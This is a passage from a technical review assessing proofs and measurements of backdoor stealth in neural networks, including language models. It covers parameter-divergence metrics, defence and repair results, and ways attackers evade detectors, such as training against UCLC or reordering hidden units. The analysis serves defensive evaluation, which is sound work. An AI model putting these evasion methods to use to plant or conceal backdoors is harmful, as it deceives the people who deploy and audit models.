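Choudhary and colleagues cover more realistic networks, but the benign models they use as a reference are less natural. They add Gaussian noise to some of the weights of one benign classifier, which gives a distribution of slightly different models. Their theorem is about distinguishing these models from backdoored models with the same kind of noise.

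They argue that this is enough because the noise barely changes the classifier's behaviour. The noisy and original models agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images. A sound detector should therefore accept the noisy models, and if it can't distinguish them from the backdoored ones, it has to accept those too.

The argument applies to a detector that must be right about every harmless model. A repository has the easier task of separating backdoored models from those that honest suppliers upload. If honest suppliers rarely add noise to finished weights, a detector that flagged the noise would catch the backdoored models and raise few false alarms. The theorem does not rule out such a detector. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their reference need not match what benign training produces.

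An evaluator who has the original model can find the noise by subtracting the original weights, but otherwise it may be hard to see. Noise with a tenth of the weights' standard deviation would widen their histogram by only 0.5%, whereas the measured width of a sample of 512 weights varies by about 3% by chance. A detector trained on many models might still find the noise, because independent noise could disturb relationships that training creates between weights. The paper's experiments don't settle this, because the detector tests included noisy and backdoored models but not the untouched originals.

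A more serious problem is that the networks in the experiments do not appear to meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the backdoor's signal to be weak compared with the noise. Specifically, the ratio of their variances, $\theta$, must become small relative to

$$k\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{t}}$$

where $d$ is the number of weights feeding each output, $t$ is the number of altered outputs, and $k$ is the number of coordinates in the hidden direction. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, $d = 512$, $t = 10$ and $k = 22$, so this expression is about 17. The paper reports that $\theta$ was between 419 and 1,164 times $k$ for this architecture, which means at least 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues respond that $\theta/k$ shows no systematic increase with $d$, but the theorem requires $\theta$ to shrink relative to the threshold.

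At this strength, an evaluator with the original model could run a very simple test by adding up the squared differences between the suspect's weights and the original's. In units of the noise variance, noise alone gives a total of about 5,120 for the ten outputs, with a standard deviation of about 100. The backdoor adds at least 92,000 on average, so totals with and without it would almost never overlap. The theorem is supposed to cover this test, because it lets the detector use the original weights.

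Accuracy on ordinary images would also distinguish many of the backdoored models from the noisy ones. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the noisy models averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points) and the backdoored models averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). If accuracy is normally distributed in both groups, flagging every model below 85% would catch about 94% of the backdoored models and only about 0.1% of the noisy ones. The test would be less useful on the vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points, or to a buyer who doesn't know how accurate the original model was.

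### What the measured advantage of 0.12 means

Choudhary and colleagues report that three existing detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had a mean advantage of 0.12, which they describe as close to random guessing. All three try to reconstruct the trigger. None compares the model's weights with those of a benign reference model, so the figure does not show how well a parameter comparison would work.

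It is also a poor estimate of those detectors' true advantage. For each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the researchers tested ten backdoored and ten noisy models and took the absolute difference between the two flag rates. Chance alone makes this difference positive. With samples this small, a useless detector that flags 30% of models in both groups would have an average measured advantage of about 0.16.

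Adding up the verdicts before comparing them avoids this problem. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 noisy ones, so it did no better than guessing. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 noisy ones, which suggests a real but modest advantage of about 0.14. FeatureRE flagged either all or none of the models in most combinations.

### A proof that covers every detector

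Bogdanov and colleagues proved the strongest kind of undetectability, for networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random Gaussian weights that turns $n$ input numbers into a smaller number $m$, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers keep different inputs reasonably far apart, without stretching or shrinking the distances between them too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the pixel values in an image file.

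For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The proof of this bound needs no hardness assumption. The researchers assume the hardness of lattice problems only to show that nobody without the secret can efficiently exploit the backdoor.

The backdoor in this work lets whoever holds the secret make a large change to the input while the output stays almost the same. An attacker might use it to make a system treat two different images as a match. In the street-sign classifier, a small change to the input, a yellow note, causes a large change in the output, turning a stop sign into a speed-limit sign. The result does not show that an attacker could hide a trigger of that kind.

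The guarantee is also weak for the network the researchers built. Its first layer reduces pictures of clothing from 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is already 0.57 before the unknown factors are included. The paper leaves calculating the exact total variation distance to future work.

A simple test from the same paper shows that the distance cannot be very close to 0. The evaluator sums the squares of the first layer's weights. For an honest layer of this size, the total averages 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634. The backdoor lowers the average by about 256, or 0.4 standard deviations, so an evaluator who set a threshold halfway between the two averages would be right about 58% of the time.

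The average square of each weight falls by only 0.13%. The KL divergence per weight is about 0.0000004 nats, but over 200,704 weights it adds up to 0.08 nats. If the layer instead reduced the 784 pixels to 8 numbers, the same test would be right only 51.4% of the time. This kind of stealth therefore requires the first layer to compress its input heavily.

### Poisoned training data

The attackers in all three proofs choose the random numbers or change the weights directly, so none of the proofs covers a backdoor planted only by poisoning the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical defences can find its effects.

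*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit. If the rule that determines which inputs count as triggered reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, poisoning cannot install it.

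Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a learnable rule and a hard rule that each depended on a secret key. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together for the learnable rule, but both stayed at chance for the hard one.

The result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggered inputs. Someone who has only downloaded a street-sign classifier has none, so they could still find it hard to recognise a poisoned model.

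## Whether low parameter divergence predicts escape from detection

Proofs of undetectability cover only a few kinds of network, so most claims of stealth rest on measurements. The usual argument is that a backdoored model's parameters differ little from a benign model's, and that a defence looking for anomalies will therefore accept the model. This argument needs four premises:

1. The measure registers what the defence uses.
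2. The model's score lies within the normal range for benign models.
3. The backdoor works.
4. The defence has no other evidence.

If all four premises hold, the argument succeeds. For example, suppose a repository checks only each street-sign classifier's highest UCLC (a measure of how strongly a channel can amplify its input) and rejects classifiers above the benign range. It will accept a classifier with a working backdoor if its highest UCLC is within that range. Few defences are this simple, and the evidence for the premises is uneven.

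### How well different measures agree

A paper on a new attack may report one metric while the defender uses another. This matters less if all metrics rank attacks in a similar order. Tajalli and colleagues tested whether they do on their 76 backdoored ResNet18 models, using ten metrics for the input, three for the features and three for the parameters. The parameter metrics were UCLC, TAC (how far the trigger moves a channel) and TUP (a combination of the two).

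They calculated the Spearman rank correlation for each pair of metrics. The correlation is 1 if two metrics rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The table shows the average correlation within each dataset. The last column converts this average into the chance that two metrics agree on which of two models has the larger footprint, which would be 50% for unrelated metrics. The conversion assumes that the scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution.

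| Metrics compared | Average correlation | Chance of agreeing on two models |
|---|---|---|
| Input with input | +0.69 | 75% |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | 72% |
| Parameter with parameter | +0.50 | 67% |
| Feature with parameter | +0.42 | 64% |
| Input with feature | −0.09 | 47% |
| Input with parameter | −0.28 | 41% |

Two parameter metrics therefore disagree on one in three pairs of models. TUP is calculated from UCLC and TAC, which could inflate the agreement among the three metrics. The correlation between UCLC and TAC is only +0.05 when models from all four datasets are pooled, but much of this drop comes from differences between datasets, since the Tiny-ImageNet models have low UCLC and high TAC. Among the 19 CIFAR-10 models, the published values have a correlation of 0.53.

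The negative correlation between input and parameter metrics suggests a trade-off in which attacks that barely change the image leave larger traces in the parameters. The trade-off is uncertain because the 76 models come from only ten attacks. When Tajalli and colleagues resampled whole attacks, the pooled correlation of −0.24 had a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. The negative correlation between the total change in pixel values and TUP was much firmer, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47.

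The correlation between feature and parameter metrics is partly due to weak backdoors, which tend to leave small traces in both features and parameters. Removing models with an attack success rate below 60% reduced the pooled correlation from +0.35 to +0.29.

A supporter of the original argument could reply that the measures don't need to agree, as long as the evaluator measures the property that the defence uses. Evaluators can test that claim by comparing footprints with the results of actual defences.

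### Comparing footprints with the results of ten defences

Tajalli and colleagues made this comparison in four steps:

1. They ran ten defences on backdoored models for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Three defences try to reconstruct the trigger, four look for poisoned or triggered samples, and three repair the model.
2. They expressed every result so that a higher number meant better evasion. For repairs, they used the ASR that remained afterwards. For detectors, they reversed the sign of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They also reversed the footprint metrics, so that a higher number meant a smaller footprint.
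3. They used regression to predict each metric and each defence result from the dataset and the initial ASR, then kept the residuals, the part that these two factors could not explain.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the residuals of each metric and those of each defence.

Without the third step, weak backdoors would distort the comparison. If one backdoor's ASR falls from 95% to 5% and another's from 10% to 5%, both end at the same value, although the defence weakened the first far more. The model with the second backdoor may also have parameters closer to those of benign models because it hardly learned the backdoor.

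Metrics were most closely associated with defences that examine the same space: input metrics with defences that reconstruct triggers, feature metrics with sample detectors, and parameter metrics with pruning and repair. No metric predicted the results of all ten defences. Low parameter divergence can therefore help a backdoor survive a defence that acts on parameters, but it is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor will evade other defences.

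The analysis has limited power. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette account for 38 of the 76 models, and those 38 come from the same ten attacks. The 16 metrics and ten defences form 160 possible pairs, and about eight of these would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

The parameter metrics also match the repair results partly because one of the three repair methods, CLP, uses UCLC to remove channels whose value is unusually high for their layer. Zheng and colleagues introduced UCLC for this pruning method. None of the ten defences compares a suspect model's weights with those of benign models, so the analysis doesn't test whether a small KS statistic or weight distance predicts evasion.

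### Twelve attacks and nine methods of repair

Xu and Koffas provide more evidence about defences that act on parameters. They tested 17 defences, including four that prune suspicious parts of the network and five that fine-tune it. Their main experiments used 12 existing attacks on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10. Most of these attacks were designed to hide the trigger in the image or to make the features of triggered images look ordinary.

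At least one of the nine pruning and fine-tuning methods reduced the ASR to below 2% for 11 of these 12 attacks, but the ASR of Narcissus never fell below 24%. Invisible triggers gave little protection. The average ASR after repair was 2.0% for WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and 31.6% for BadNets, which uses a visible patch.

Grond, the researchers' own attack, limits UCLC during training and did much better. Its ASR after the nine repairs averaged 92.7%, with a minimum of 80.1%.

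An experiment on another network, InceptionNeXt, gives the best evidence that the limit on UCLC caused this. The researchers trained Grond with and without the limit, using the same trigger. Without the limit, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM, which shrinks unusually large weights, reduced the ASR from 96.8% to 2.4%. With the limit, which makes the backdoor less concentrated, the ASR after FT-SAM was still 92.0%.

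The advantage did not hold in every test. In 24 further tests, which combined four architectures, two ways of producing the trigger and three fine-tuning methods, Grond's ASR fell below 60% seven times, with a low of 2.2%.

### A rough test across the two studies

Eight attacks worked in both studies on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. The table combines the footprints from Tajalli and colleagues with the repair results from Xu and Koffas. The poisoning rate is 5% for every attack except DFBA.

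| Attack | UCLC | TUP | ASR after CLP | Average ASR after nine repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grond | 3.60 | 1.87 | 87.9% | 92.7% |
| DFST | 6.16 | 3.70 | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| WaNet | 6.33 | 9.30 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Blend | 6.49 | 3.68 | 0.5% | 52.1% |
| BadNets | 6.59 | 16.2 | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Narcissus | 7.37 | 2.15 | 97.8% | 73.2% |
| BppAttack | 9.42 | 21.0 | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.6% | 32.6% |

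If a small footprint predicts survival, attacks with low scores should have a high attack success rate (ASR) after repair. The rank correlation in this direction, using ASR averaged over nine repairs, is 0.12 for UCLC, 0.67 for TAC and 0.74 for TUP. With eight attacks, a correlation must be about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. TUP only just reaches this, and testing three metrics makes it more likely that one will do so by chance. The models also come from separate training runs with somewhat different settings, which adds noise.

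UCLC did not predict the results of CLP, even though both use the same quantity (the rank correlation was 0.05). One reason is that CLP compares each channel with the others in its layer, whereas the table gives the highest UCLC in the whole network. If that maximum is in a layer where every channel scores high, CLP may find no outlier. Another reason is that the UCLC values for DFST, WaNet, Blend and BadNets differ by less than the usual variation between seeds.

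### Removing a backdoor is not the same as detecting it

The nine repair methods do not test whether a model is backdoored. For example, someone who downloads a street-sign classifier can fine-tune it as a precaution without suspecting a backdoor. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning is persistent, but it may still be easy to detect.

DFBA's ASR was still 100% after two of the five fine-tuning methods, yet both UCLC and DFBScanner easily reveal it. WaNet's ASR fell below 5% after every repair method in the study, but its UCLC was close to the benign value.

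The weights that reveal a backdoor may also differ from those that make it work. Khilar could identify a trigger from the changes in a language model's early layers. But after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%.

A low ASR after repair can also be misleading, because a repair that wrecks the model lowers the ASR too. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, recommend running the same repair on a "never-poisoned twin", a model trained with the same recipe, schedule and seed as the backdoored model but with almost no poisoned images. Of the eight repair methods they tested on BadNets, seven reduced the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually destroyed it. Removing a backdoor cannot explain these losses, because the twin had no working backdoor.

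Their results also varied with the set-up. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.5% in one set of experiments but only to 37% in another, which used a related network and a lower poisoning rate. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found similar variation in more than 3,000 experiments with different datasets, architectures and attacks.

Even a real drop in attack success rate (ASR) may be temporary. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that traces of a backdoor can remain after repair and an attacker may be able to reactivate them.

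### Did Grond evade detection because its parameters looked normal?

Xu and Koffas also tested Grond with five methods for detecting backdoored models. At a 5% poisoning rate, two methods each flagged 5 of 20 Grond models, one flagged 3 and two flagged none. These detection rates are low, but the results table gives no false positive rates for comparison.

The five methods look for a trigger or features associated with it, and do not compare the suspect's weights with those of benign models. Grond may therefore have evaded them because of its trigger, a faint pattern that imitates features of the target class. The researchers suggest that one of the detectors failed because it depends on triggered images having distinctive features. Grond had low parameter divergence and was poorly detected, but the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

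Unicorn was one of two methods that flagged no Grond models, but the researchers explain that it tends to report every class as the attacker's target, even in benign models. Its failure to flag Grond models is therefore better evidence of a weakness in Unicorn than of Grond's stealthiness.

### Low compared with what?

A small footprint can still be abnormal, as Grond's low UCLC on CIFAR-10 suggested. Tajalli and colleagues also ranked the backdoored models within each dataset by parameter footprint. On average, Grond was at the 19th percentile and DFBA at the 91st. The ranking included no benign models, so Grond's low percentile does not show that it looks normal.

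Supporters of the original argument can answer that many defences, including CLP, reject only high scores, so an abnormally low score wouldn't expose a backdoor. But the stealth then depends on the defender not adding a lower threshold, which is easy to do because it requires no new measurements, only enough benign models to set it.

### How well must the backdoor work?

Because failed backdoors can look stealthy, Tajalli and colleagues searched for models that best combined a high ASR with a small footprint. BppAttack and DFBA had very small input footprints and an ASR close to 100%, so there was almost no trade-off in the input. For parameter footprints, the two smallest among the best combinations belonged to Grond models with ASRs of 76.6% and 92.9%. Models with an ASR close to 100% had larger ones.

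A backdoor with a modest ASR can still be dangerous. If a yellow note makes a classifier misread 30% of stop signs, the fault is serious, even though a study that requires an ASR of 60% would exclude the model. The minimum ASR should therefore depend on the harm a successful trigger can cause. A high minimum keeps failed backdoors from ranking first in a comparison of attacks, but a safety check on a car needs a much lower one.

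### What else a defender can examine

A defender who has the training data may not need to examine the parameters. Xu and Koffas tested a method called CT, which trains a model on the suspect data together with randomly labelled clean images. The random labels disrupt what the model learns about ordinary images but leave the link between trigger and target intact. CT then flags the training images for which the model still predicts the dataset's label.

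When Grond poisoned 5% of the images, CT found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the clean ones, so Grond's low parameter divergence did not protect it from detection. At a poisoning rate of 2.5%, however, CT did worse than guessing, flagging 9% of the poisoned images and 15% of the clean ones. CT also requires the training data, so a buyer cannot use it if the supplier keeps that data private.

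Defenders can also monitor a model while it runs. The method in *Watch the Weights* checks prompts against the main directions of weight change. It flagged 93% to 100% of triggered prompts the first time they appeared, with a false positive rate below 1%. A single distance between the old and new weights would discard the directions this method uses.

A failed detector's scores may also be useful. In the Grond experiments, IBD-PSC, a detector of triggered images, had a detection rate of 0% at every poisoning rate. But at a 1% poisoning rate, its AUC was 0.06, which means it almost always rated triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.94. A defender could not have known in advance to reverse them, and the reversed detector would miss BadNets. However, a detector that flagged both unusually high and unusually low scores might catch both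 Grond and BadNets.

Methods that examine a model's weights can fail under different conditions from those that examine its activations or outputs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored language models with their base models using all three types of evidence. The best method used weights, and in 11 of 12 settings its ten highest-ranked tokens included a word or word fragment that identified the backdoor. Methods based on activations and outputs could easily fail when training had penalised the model for hinting at the backdoor on ordinary prompts, but the weight-based methods still worked. When the researchers changed which weights carried the backdoor, the weight-based methods failed and the others succeeded.

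The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) recommends combining parameter checks with cleaning the training data, examining the model's internal representations, and monitoring it in use.

Many defenders cannot do all of this. A repository that scans thousands of uploaded files may have no training data and no time to run every model. For such a defender, the assumption that there is no other evidence is nearly true. But the weights contain far more information than any one score, and a second detector may catch a backdoor that the first missed, as in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

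### Does high divergence predict detection?

High parameter divergence might guarantee detection even if low divergence doesn't guarantee escape, but only if the defender can measure the divergence and knows that it is abnormal.

DFBA meets both conditions for UCLC. Its UCLC values were between 17.7 and 21.2 on the four datasets, compared with 4.2 to 6.1 for the benign models. Its TAC is even more extreme, but that doesn't help a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

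Some large parameter differences have harmless causes, such as a different seed or, in the Qwen audit, a larger model. Anomalies are also weak evidence of a backdoor, because the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* flagged all 17 clean models as suspicious.

High divergence can even make a backdoor harder to find. Reordering the model's hidden units was one of the changes that defeated the weight-based methods of Petrowitsch and colleagues. Subtracting the base model then produces large differences unrelated to the backdoor. These would sharply increase a simple distance but obscure the backdoor's signal in methods that analyze the differences. A defender might recover the signal by matching the two models' units before subtracting.

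High divergence also doesn't predict whether a repair will work. Against DFBA, all four pruning methods reduced the attack success rate below 10%, but two of the fine-tuning methods left it at 100%. Pruning can remove the single channel the backdoor uses in each layer, but fine-tuning on clean images may hardly change that channel if those images never activate it.

### When the score becomes a target

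The correlations between footprint scores and defence results come mostly from attacks that were not designed to lower the score. They may not hold for a model trained to have a low score.

Grond shows this in a mild form, since its training reliably lowered UCLC but not TAC. When Xu and Koffas added Grond's limit on UCLC to other attacks, those attacks became better at surviving a pruning method that doesn't use UCLC. UCLC therefore captures something that matters to defences, but the improvement was clear for BadNets, Blend and Narcissus and small for WaNet and BppAttack.

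Khilar's method failed more completely, missing the trigger in every model trained to keep the method's statistic low. Khilar also had to abandon three successive rules for choosing which layers to examine, because an attack that required few resources defeated each one. Khilar concludes that a defender should not choose layers by how much the suspect model's weights have changed, since the attacker controls those changes.

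Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that very few tested a defence against attackers who knew how the defence worked. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST.

Tajalli and colleagues warn that attackers can game any fixed benchmark by training against its metrics, and recommend using several different measures instead of one standard score. An evaluator can also keep some measures private or choose them after the attack is complete.

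### What a claim of stealth should report

Tajalli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation state what the attacker controls, the poisoning rate, the benign accuracy and the attack success rate. A paper that claims stealth should specify whether it means stealth in the input, the features or the parameters, or resistance to a defence. A paper that claims stealth in general should report at least one metric each for the input, the features and the parameters.

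They also suggest which metrics to combine:

- For the input, a measure of pixel changes and a measure of how different the images look to a person.
- For the features, a measure of how far triggered and clean images separate overall, plus one that compares them class by class if the triggered images form several groups.
- For the parameters, a measure of the response to the trigger and a measure of the influence of individual channels, such as TAC and UCLC.

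When the metrics disagree, the paper should report the disagreement, because it often shows where the backdoor left a trace.

This template would prevent many misleading claims, but it doesn't require the range of scores for benign models or the false positive rates of detectors. A paper should also report these, and disclose whether the attack's training targeted any of the metrics.

For the street-sign classifier, an invented report that meets these requirements might contain the following results:

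| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Training data only, 1% poisoned |
| Effectiveness | ASR 95%, benign accuracy 0.3 points below the matched controls |
| Highest UCLC | 6.8, compared with 5.5 to 7.4 in 39 matched benign controls |
| Highest TAC | 9.1, compared with 2.0 to 4.6 in the same controls |
| Metrics targeted in training | None |
| Detector trained on weights | Flagged 14 of 20 backdoored models and 1 of 40 benign ones |

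The full table shows that some channels respond unusually strongly to the trigger, and that a detector with access to only the weights catches most models produced by this attack. A paper that reported only the UCLC could still call this backdoor stealthy.
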